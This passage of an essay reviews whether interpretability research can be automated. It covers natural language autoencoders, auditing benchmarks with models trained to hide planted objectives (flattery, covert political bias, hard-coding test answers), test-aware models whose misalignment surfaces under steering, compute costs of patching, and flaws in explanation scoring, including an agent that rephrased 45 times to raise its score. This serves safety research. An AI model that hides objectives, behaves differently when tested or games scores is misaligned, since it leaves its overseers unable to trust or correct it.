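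In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe activations in text rather than with a fixed list of features. They train one copy of a model to turn an activation **h** into a written description, and a shortened copy to turn the description back into an activation **ĥ**. Training minimises ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖², the squared distance between the two. The reconstructed activations account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals.

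This objective doesn't require the text to be true. A description of a passage about a dynasty might include a king who isn't in the passage. But the text has some connection to what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the team edited the description to suggest "mouse", converted the edit into a change in the activations, and redirected the rhyme about half the time. An agent can compute neurons, features, weight components or written descriptions, but it needs a further standard to decide which to use.

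### Who has the weights

Only people who have a model's weights have full access to its internals. Companies such as Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so outside researchers can send prompts but cannot read or patch activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method inside Anthropic to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They also published code and trained versions for popular open models, which outside researchers can use.

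Downloadable weights may also not be enough. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The written descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A researcher with only the weights could have formed the same hypothesis but could not have searched the training data for the fault.

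If AI automates the study of the most capable models, that automation will happen mainly inside a few companies. Outsiders can develop methods on open models and hope that companies apply them to closed ones.

### Searching for planted objectives

Researchers can test whether access helps by planting a flaw in a model, because they then know the right answer. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of colleagues to find it. Anthropic later gave the same model to an agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools.

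The agent found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If the runs were independent, just ten would include at least one success 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). The combined rate was lower, so the agents may have missed the same things, or the system may have failed to recognise some correct answers.

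Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both "key to winning". This is evidence that access helps, but only from a single model, which Anthropic also used to develop the agent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested agents on an adapted version of the task. Agents with natural language autoencoders found the root cause more often than the baselines, and could succeed without the training data.

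### Comparing tools on 56 models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. For example, one copy flatters every user, and another secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then trained the models to conceal the behaviour, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

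The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had one additional tool in most conditions. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a language-model judge found the planted behaviour among them. The team ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

Three of the black-box tools were ways of prompting a model outside an ordinary chat. In text completion, the model continues raw text. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. The team tested each tool alone and in an assisted version, where a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

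| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |

The five white-box tools had much less effect. Two steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, one towards honesty and the other towards the state it is in when it begins to confess. The other three were sparse autoencoder features, the logit lens (which converts activations from a middle layer into predicted words) and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The tools' average effect depended on how the team had trained the target model.

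| Target model's training | Average white-box result compared with chat alone |
|---|---|
| Documents, milder concealment | 6.7 points higher |
| Conversations, milder concealment | Within one point |
| Documents, stronger concealment | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations, stronger concealment | 3.8 points lower |

These differences average close to zero across the four groups. Honesty steering lowers the average considerably, because it reduced overall success to 22.3%. The other four tools average about three points above chat alone, still far behind assisted prompting. On the hardest group, the models trained on conversations with stronger concealment, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 points.

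The artificial targets may even have favoured white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a flaw that developed during ordinary training might be more diffuse.

However, the agent had far less than full access. The autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools each returned a fixed report on 50 prompts chosen in advance. The agent could not choose which activations to read, patch an activation from one run into another, or write its own analysis. AuditBench therefore measures the value of some packaged tools, and a capable agent might learn more with full access.

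### The gap between a tool and its user

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator agent. They put the tool's output into a single prompt and asked Haiku 4.5 for ten guesses at the behaviour, or had a judge check whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools that did well in these tests did not help the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap comes from agents not using the tools they had. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, they never used it. When they used prefilling, they often supplied words that the model would probably have produced anyway. Other tools distracted them. Steering models towards honesty often produced false reports of faults, which the agents then spent their time investigating.

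Agents also failed to form the right hypothesis from good evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for this kind of cheating.

The tools worked better on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. In the group trained on documents with milder concealment, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with the autoencoder and in 14 with activation oracles. Features related to AI governance led the agent to ask about policy. Assisted prefilling and assisted text completion still did slightly better, each succeeding in 15 runs.

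### Poor tools or poor users

One possible reply is that white-box tools contain useful information, but agents are bad at using tools that people designed for their own use. The black-box results support this, since the three prompting methods gained about 17 to 23 points when a second model wrote the prompts, even though the methods stayed the same. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

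More recent evidence suggests that better users would not be enough. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma made a coding error because of misleading parameter names. For each behaviour, an agent made various edits to the prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. A second agent then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

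Some of the predicting agents, which mostly used Claude Opus 4.8, saw only the transcript. Others could also make five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with three families of predicting models, and after manual and automated attempts to improve the agents' use of the tools. Karvonen and colleagues had picked these tools because each had helped in earlier searches for planted behaviours.

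The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. The agents could generally see both in the transcript already. So the problem on this task seems to be the tools themselves. They might still help with more sophisticated behaviours, or with finding out what a model believes, where no edit to the prompt would give a clear answer.

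A direct test of the reply would give people and agents the same models, with and without the same white-box tool. If *H* is the success rate for people and *A* the rate for agents, poor tool use predicts that

*H*(with) − *H*(without) > *A*(with) − *A*(without).

Testing people and agents with and without a tool would help show whether theAI agents or the tool is the problem. It would be the agents if people gained much more from the tool, and the tool if neither group gained anything. In Anthropic's original game, three of the four human teams found the hidden objective, far above the agent's 13% success rate, but the people may have been better investigators even without the tools. The comparison would need many people, because the same person can't search for the same behaviour once with the tool and again without it.

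Such an experiment would still test only the tools people have built so far. To learn how much full access helps, researchers would also have to let a strong agent choose which activations to read and change, and compare it with an equally strong agent that has the best prompting tools and the same budget.

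## How cheap and fast the experiments are

The second premise of the case for early automation is that interpretability experiments need little computing power and finish quickly. This is true of most experiments on a model like GPT-2 Small, but the computing power needed rises steeply with the size of the model and the length of the text.

### Patching every head

Running a model once over a text, which researchers call a forward pass, takes about 2 × *N* × *T* arithmetic operations. *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *T* is the number of tokens. Patching each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads on 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens takes 144,000 forward passes, or

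2 × 124,000,000 × 20 × 144 × 1,000 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁴ operations.

A graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic rate for a modern one, would finish in about seven seconds.

A hypothetical large model might use 400 billion weights per token and have 12,800 heads. Running the same experiment on it with 1,000 prompts of 2,000 tokens each would take about 2 × 10²² operations, or six and a half years on one GPU. Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight per training token, so the same number of operations could train a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens.

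Smaller components make the problem worse. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position when Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, processes one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching them one at a time would take about 4 × 10²³ operations, more than it took to train GPT-3.

### Estimating all the patches at once

Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. In the version described by Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, it has four steps:

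1. Run the model on the clean input and save its activations.
2. Do the same with the corrupted input.
3. Run a backward pass on the corrupted input. This calculates the gradient, which is how fast the output score changes as each activation changes.
4. For each activation, multiply the gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted values.

If *M* is the output score, *a* the corrupted activation and δ the change that the patch makes, the true effect and its estimate are

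true effect = *M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*)

estimate = ∇*M*(*a*) · δ

For example, if the logit difference rises by 0.3 for each unit of an activation and the patch adds two units, the estimated effect is 0.6. The first three steps provide the numbers for every component, so the amount of computation hardly depends on how many components there are. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes per prompt. Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold speed-up for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. On the hypothetical large model, patching all the heads would take 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 18 hours on one GPU, instead of 2 × 10²² operations.

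The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation. Kramár and colleagues found two common cases in which this assumption makes important components look unimportant. In the first, an attention head attends almost entirely to one token, so a small change has almost no effect, but the full patch would move its attention elsewhere. For example, if the attention weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and the patch moves *x* from 6 to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the slope at *x* = 6 predicts a fall of only 0.02.

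In the second, a component has two large effects that nearly cancel. If it raises the score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its total effect is 0.1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.01.

Kramár and colleagues fix the first problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For the second, they run a backward pass for each layer with that layer's contribution blocked, then average the sizes of the estimates. They also recommend checking the highest-ranked components by actually patching them. This catches components that the estimate ranks too high, but not those it ranks too low. Checking the top 100 heads of the large model would bring the total to about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, or 19 days on one GPU.

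### How accurate the estimates are

Attribution patching can find roughly the right components even when its estimates of their effects are inaccurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied it to the connections between components and compared it with ACDC, the earlier program for finding circuits. Attribution patching recovered the published circuits better overall across three tasks. But on the one task where the team also ran exact patching on every connection, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects. The team didn't run exact patching on the other two tasks because it required too much computation, even on GPT-2 Small.

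Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's errors on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching found 95% of the 20 most important heads. But it ranked one head that detects repeated names 27th when its true rank was 7th, so an agent that checked only the top 20 would have missed it.

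Their correction accounts for how the gradient changes along the way. It reduced the error on that task from 18% to 12%, and to 3% when they divided the patch into five smaller steps. On a fact-recall task with Llama 3.1 8B, which has about eight billion weights, five steps only reduced the error from 53% to 49%. In one case, a single-step correction more than doubled the error. The correction also takes more compute because it needs a separate calculation for each head, although the team could get most of the benefit by correcting only the heads that a reliability score flagged. They tested no model with more than nine billion weights, so the errors on a model with hundreds of billions are largely unknown.

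Experiments can also take much longer than their operation counts suggest. Zhang and Wang estimate that a competing method, which calculates ten gradients per head, would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models of eight billion weights or more. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, that method should take less than six hours on Llama 3.1 8B with 200 prompts of about 20 tokens each. Short prompts probably leave most of a GPU's capacity unused, so the GPU times given here are closer to a minimum than a forecast.

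### Training the tools and running the agents

Training sparse autoencoders takes much more computing power than patching a small model. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 of them on Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. This took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, or over 6 × 10²² operations.

The project also had to save about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly 22 million gigabytes. For each token, one layer of the nine-billion-weight Gemma model produces 3,584 activations at each place where the team attached an autoencoder. At four bytes per activation, eight billion tokens take up about 100 tebibytes for each such place. Storing the activations for 10 to 100 days was still typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them, and it let the team retrain autoencoders with different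 settings.

Google released its Gemma autoencoders, so an agent that labels Gemma's features can download them and avoid the cost of training. Testing a new kind of autoencoder still requires training one. At the speeds Lieberum and colleagues report, training an autoencoder with 131,000 features takes about a day on eight of Google's older chips. Hobbhahn ranks testing autoencoder variants as the easiest interpretability work to automate, though some other interpretability work costs much less.

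Interpretability tools have needed more resources as models have grown. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers models of up to 27 billion weights and required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as the first version. It includes cross-layer transcoders, a related tool for tracing computations that span several layers, but only for the models with 270 million and one billion weights. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* warns that circuit analysis can require a great deal of computing power on larger models, and suggests using tools with fewer features to reduce it.

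The agents need computing power too. Suppose an agent also uses 400 billion weights per token and processes 200,000 tokens while it plans an experiment, writes the code and interprets the result. That takes 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, more than 200 times as many as patching every head in GPT-2 Small. The table compares these computations, assuming the same GPU speed for each.

| Work | Operations | Time on one GPU |
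|---|---|---|
| Patching all heads in GPT-2 Small | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 7 seconds |
| One agent session of 200,000 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 27 minutes |
| Attribution patching on the large model | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 18 hours |
| The same, plus exact patching of 100 heads | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 19 days |
| Exact patching of all heads in the large model | 2 × 10²² | 6.5 years |
| Training the first Gemma Scope | Over 6 × 10²² | Over 20 years |

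### Comparison with capabilities experiments

Many capabilities experiments require a training run, which takes far more compute than patching a model of the same size. Training a model the size of GPT-2 Small on 2.5 billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, 2,600 times as many as patching all its heads. Training the hypothetical large model on eight trillion tokens would take about 900 times as many operations as patching all its heads exactly.

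But capabilities researchers rarely test an idea by training their largest model, and often start with small ones. Training a model with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, slightly less than attribution patching with 100 exact checks on the large model. Some capabilities work, such as improving an agent's tools and instructions, requires no training. Interpretability researchers can use small models too, but a small model may not have the behaviour they want to explain. Interpretability's advantage in compute therefore depends on how well each field can learn about large models from small ones.

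### When hardware becomes the limit

Cheap experiments help automation because an agent can try more ideas in a day and quickly correct its mistakes. They also make labour more likely to be the bottleneck, in which case adding AI labour speeds up the research.

Suppose ten researchers can each set up and interpret five experiments a day, on hardware that could run 5,000 a day. They run 50, so most of the hardware is idle. Agents that do the work of 1,000 researchers could run all 5,000. If each experiment were a training run and the hardware could manage only 60 a day, the same agents would increase the number only from 50 to 60. This is why Wehner gives interpretability a high compute rating and Heimersheim suggests that hardware limits it less.

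Once agents are plentiful, however, hardware limits interpretability as well. A thousand GPUs can perform about 8.6 × 10²¹ operations a day. If each attempt includes one agent session of 200,000 tokens, that is enough for about:

- 54,000 attempts that patch every head in GPT-2 Small;
- 1,300 attempts that use attribution patching on the large model;
- 50 attempts that also patch 100 of its heads exactly;
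- 70 attempts that train a model with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens.

In the GPT-2 Small case, the agent uses over 99% of the computing power, so a more efficient agent would help, but more efficient experiments would save less than 1% of the total. On the large model, the experiments use nearly all the computing power, and researchers can make fewer attempts per day with careful patching than they can by training small models. Interpretability therefore has a large hardware advantage when researchers study small models, but could lose it when they study the most capable ones.

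### Long reasoning and complex environments

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that the field's methods were poorly suited to the behaviours that now matter most, and that most techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly because it was disappointed with the progress.

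Experiments also take more compute and time when the model reasons at length. In the IOI task, researchers patch a head and read the effect from the next token. If a model writes 20,000 tokens before it acts, a patch near the start can change everything that follows. The model also picks its words partly at random, so researchers have to generate many continuations to measure an average effect. With 50 continuations per patch, patching one head of the large model on 1,000 prompts would take 8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about three months on one GPU. Patching all 12,800 heads would take about half as much compute as training the model. Attribution patching doesn't solve this, because an ordinary gradient cannot follow an effect through randomly chosen words. If the model is also using tools or waiting for a program to finish, each run may take hours however many GPUs are available.

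Experienced researchers tell newcomers that they can learn interpretability on their own because it needs only modest computing power and has short feedback loops. A beginner can rent a GPU, finish a small project in one to five days, and find out within minutes or hours whether an experiment works. But the researchers also warn that it takes weeks to learn when to abandon a project and months to learn which ideas are good. Cheap experiments mainly help beginners learn faster what works in a single experiment, rather than how to make these broader judgments.

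The advice and the challenge are compatible, because beginners can choose simple behaviours and small models. Some useful experiments on leading models are also cheap. Google DeepMind describes how Anthropic's usual tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite the effort researchers had put into them. The DeepMind team now recommends trying simple methods such as prompting, probes and steering first. It also counts agents that carry out investigations among the field's successes.

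The team's own work on sparse autoencoders shows that fast experiments do not guarantee fast progress. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders reconstruct activations with few active features, but could not tell how much a given improvement helped with understanding a model. It learned far more by testing the autoencoders on specific tasks, such as whether classifiers built on their features work better on unfamiliar data, which they mostly did not. An agent that could run the reconstruction tests a thousand times faster would still have needed the task-based tests to learn this.

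## Scoring an explanation by simulation

Fast experiments help an automated researcher only if it can tell good results from bad ones. The third premise of the case for early automation is that a program can do this for written explanations. The best-known method, simulation scoring, tests whether a reader can use an explanation to predict what happens inside the network. It comes from OpenAI's 2023 study *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL. A neuron is a single unit in one of the model's non-attention layers.

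### From activations to a score

The method has four steps:

1. A program runs GPT-2 XL on many text excerpts and records the neuron's activation on each token.
2. GPT-4, acting as the explainer, sees the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly and writes a short explanation, such as "color-related words".
3. GPT-4, now acting as the simulator, sees only the explanation and some test excerpts. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
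4. The program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the simulation score.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means that they are no better than chance. If *aᵢ* is the real activation on token *i*, *pᵢ* the prediction, and *ā* and *p̄* their averages, the score is

*r* = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*pᵢ* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² × Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)²).

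Suppose a neuron responds to days of the week and to months, but the explanation mentions only days. On a six-token text with one day and one month, the real activations are 0, 0, 8, 0, 6, 0 and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0. The numerator is 51 and the denominator is √(67.3 × 67.5) ≈ 67.4, so the score is 0.76. The explanation scores well despite omitting one of the neuron's two triggers. If the text had contained no month, the score would have been a perfect 1.

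The score depends heavily on the choice of test text. Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random excerpts may contain no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, which became the usual practice. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found significantly lower scores on random excerpts alone, although autoencoder features still scored higher than the alternatives.

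The OpenAI team also tried a more direct test called ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe as the study's gold standard. A program replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 XL runs, and measures how much the model's output changes. It then does the same with the neuron's average activation:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predictions) / (change with average).

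If replacing the neuron's activations with the predictions changes the output by 0.02, and replacing them with their average changes it by 0.05, the score is 0.6. This test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation, which it found a reasonable substitute. It also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, in case GPT-4 was writing explanations that only another copy of GPT-4 could use.

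### Few neurons scored well

OpenAI reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about one in 300) had explanations scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Even a score of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variation in the activations unexplained, since the predictions account for 0.8² = 64% of it.

The average score for neurons in layer 10, for example, was only 0.147. When the team searched that layer for directions that were easy to explain, the average rose to 0.718. Part of the low average therefore came from choosing neurons as the unit to explain. But the search adjusted the directions using their scores, so it was bound to find ones that scored well.

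Scores rose slowly as the explainer model improved, but fell sharply as the model being explained grew larger. This is discouraging for automation, because people most want to understand the largest models. Autoencoder features have since made the task easier. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that these features score significantly higher than neurons.

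### Cheaper tests

Paulo and colleagues also replaced simulation with two simpler tasks, which don't require the model to predict a number for every token. In detection, a language model reads an explanation and a passage, and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model decides whether the feature is active on those tokens. The team argues that little is lost, because an autoencoder feature is active in less than 0.01% of passages, so knowing when it is active matters more than knowing how strongly.

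Detection and fuzzing can also expose explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the explanation mentions only the word "stop", a simulator can mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

The table gives the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each.

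| Test | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper kind of simulation needs token probabilities, which the companies behind leading closed models do not provide. Detection and fuzzing gave similar scores with Llama and Claude, but simulation scores were higher with Claude. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the cost of detection and fuzzing on Llama with the cost of simulation on Claude, so the saving may be larger than the columns show.

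Fuzzing and detection, which are cheaper than simulation, correlated with human ratings about as well as simulation did. On 81 explanations, the rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. An even cheaper test, which compares the explanation and the passages using a small text-embedding model, costs about $50 per 100,000 features, but its correlation was only 0.32.

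At these prices, using Llama to run detection on the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $176,000. Writing the explanations would cost about $6,000, based on the team's estimate of $200 per million features, so checking them would still be most of the expense. But $176,000 is a small sum for a large AI company, and far less than it would cost to pay people to check the same explanations.

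### High scores for inaccurate explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations, sampling 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that should activate the neuron and put them into sentences. The team also searched a large body of text for anything that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered it.

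Precision is the share of inputs matching the explanation that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating inputs that the explanation covers. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron, explained as "years, specifically four-digit years", responded to 1959 in one sentence but not to 2003 in another. The explanations did contain some information, since their combined score was 0.56 when paired with their own neurons and zero when paired with random ones.

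Among these 300 neurons, which all scored between 0.8 and 1, explanations with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1). A narrow range of scores weakens any correlation, so simulation scores may still separate good explanations from terrible ones.

An explanation that is too broad can still score well, mainly because of the choice of test text. OpenAI's score used five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score despite being wrong about 2001.

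Detection has a similar problem. Suppose an explanation lets a model recognise every passage that activates a feature and 99% of those that don't. On a test with equal numbers of each, the explanation scores 99.5%. But if one passage in 10,000 of ordinary text activates the feature, then in a million passages the model would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so only about 1% of the flagged passages would activate the feature. Inactive passages that closely resemble active ones would make a harder test, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that selecting inactive examples needs more work.

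Other researchers have found similar faults in a wide range of tests. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and Yan (2025) drastically changed the labels marking which inputs contain a concept, and found that many common metrics still gave the same score. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that most evaluations check only whether an explanation fits the inputs that activate a neuron most. It still uses correlation as its measure, which suggests that correlation is sound if the test inputs are well chosen. The top inputs may also be a poor guide to what a neuron does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that the highest activations account for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that lower activations often come from very different inputs.

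Huang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons as the explanations imply. If a neuron represents years, replacing its activation on "The year after 2023 is" with its activation for a different year should change the model's answer. The team found little or no causal effect. However, this may have more to do with neurons than with GPT-4's explanations. A classifier that used 16 neurons with similar explanations recognised a concept with a combined score of 0.73, but one that used 16 random neurons scored 0.69. The information was spread so widely that no single neuron was likely to control the answer.

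### Random networks and random samples

A simulation score is also supposed to reflect something the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models of many sizes with random numbers, so that the networks had learned nothing, and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. In many settings, features from these random networks scored about as well as features from the trained models.

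Even a network with random weights produces different activations for different words, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "Tuesday". The explanation "the word Tuesday" would be true and deserve its high score. But the feature comes from the text, and we can't learn from it what training did to the network. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same tests on a randomised network for comparison, and measuring how abstract the features are. They still consider the usual scores useful but insufficient.

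The scores also depend heavily on luck. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 2026) repeatedly scored the same features from two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 would mean each feature always gets the same score, and anything below 0.5 counts as poor.

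Simulation and detection scores stayed reliable, at 0.82 to 0.93, when the team rephrased an explanation. When the team drew a new random sample of activating examples, reliability fell to about zero for simulation, and to 0.18 and 0.07 for detection on the two models. The ten highest-scoring features overlapped between samples about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing, which had agreed best with people in 2024, was unreliable under every change, including rephrasing.

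Repeating the test and averaging the scores would make the result more reliable. If one sample has reliability *r*, the average of *k* samples has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For detection, reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take about 14 samples on one model and 40 on the other. Forty rounds of detection with Llama would cost more than one round of token-by-token simulation, so much of the saving from using detection would disappear.

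Averages over many features are much steadier than scores for single features. Mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, so a large difference between two averages can be meaningful. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a detection-style test to evaluate a network designed to have few active neurons. The average over 100 neurons was 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary network of the same width, a gap that is probably too wide to be luck. By contrast, van der Ben and colleagues found that differences between types of sparse autoencoder were mostly small, and that one type could do better on one metric and worse on another. An agent trying to improve autoencoders would often be pursuing differences this small.

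### When experts score worse than the pipeline

In the forum post *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne tried to improve on Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released for writing and scoring explanations. They first examined its explanations of 50 autoencoder features from a small Gemma model, and judged that 19 of the explanations (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and another seven described the input when the feature was about which token comes next. Three were unclear or too wordy, and two were false.

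The pair then built an agent that could test its hypotheses on new text, look for counterexamples and steer the model. They also asked interpretability experts to explain the features by hand. The table compares the average scores on 27 features, from evaluations that used Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Source of the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
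| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that many autoencoder features have no clean description, which would limit how high any explanation could score. That may explain why the agent did no better than Delphi, but it cannot explain why the experts did so much worse, because all three described the same features. Even on the five features most concentrated on a single token, the experts averaged 70.0%, compared with 89.5% for Delphi.

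Individual cases suggest a problem with the score. Delphi explained one feature as "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. A careful reader could recognise "so far" just as easily from the expert's version, so Haiku 4.5 probably handled the longer description badly. The expert described another feature as predicting a next token related to applications, and scored 55%. Delphi described that feature's input and scored 85.5%, although the pair considered this the wrong kind of explanation.

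The evidence so far suggests that the score is more at fault than the experts, but the experts may share some of the blame. They wrote their explanations to meet the same criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne used to judge quality, and no independent panel compared the results. One expert explanation scored 30.5%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It held up in manual testing, but an explanation is still flawed if a second reader applies it backwards. Having other people use all three sets of explanations to predict activations on difficult examples would show how much of the gap comes from Haiku 4.5.

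The agent's behaviour is the more worrying result for automation. On one feature, it tested four theories, then rephrased its explanation 45 times without investigating further, which raised its score by two percentage points. It rarely used its steering tool, because what it learned from steering did not raise the score. Both the agent and Delphi scored lower than a simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one.

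Gains like these can arise by chance. Suppose an agent writes 45 explanations that are all 80% accurate, and tests each on a different set of 200 passages. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 2.8 percentage points, so the highest of the 45 scores will on average be about six points too high. If the agent reuses the same passages, the gains can instead come from adapting its wording to them. Either way, the agent needs a fresh test at the end, as Pfau's protocol requires.

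### Seven metrics instead of one

One response is to use several tests, so that an explanation has to do well on all of them. In May 2026, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, presented InterpAgent, which writes competing explanations of a feature and tests each on new prompts. For each explanation, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. This partly answers Huang and colleagues, because the similar prompts can expose an explanation that is too broad. The agent then ranks the explanations by their average position on seven metrics:

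- **Detection:** whether a language model can tell which prompts activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** whether it accepts highlighted tokens as the cause of the activation.
- **Surprisal:** how much better it thinks the explanation fits activating prompts than inactive ones.
- **Embedding similarity:** how much closer the explanation is to activating prompts in a text-embedding model.
- **Statistical significance:** whether activations are higher on the activating prompts than chance would explain.
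- **Effect size:** how large that difference is.
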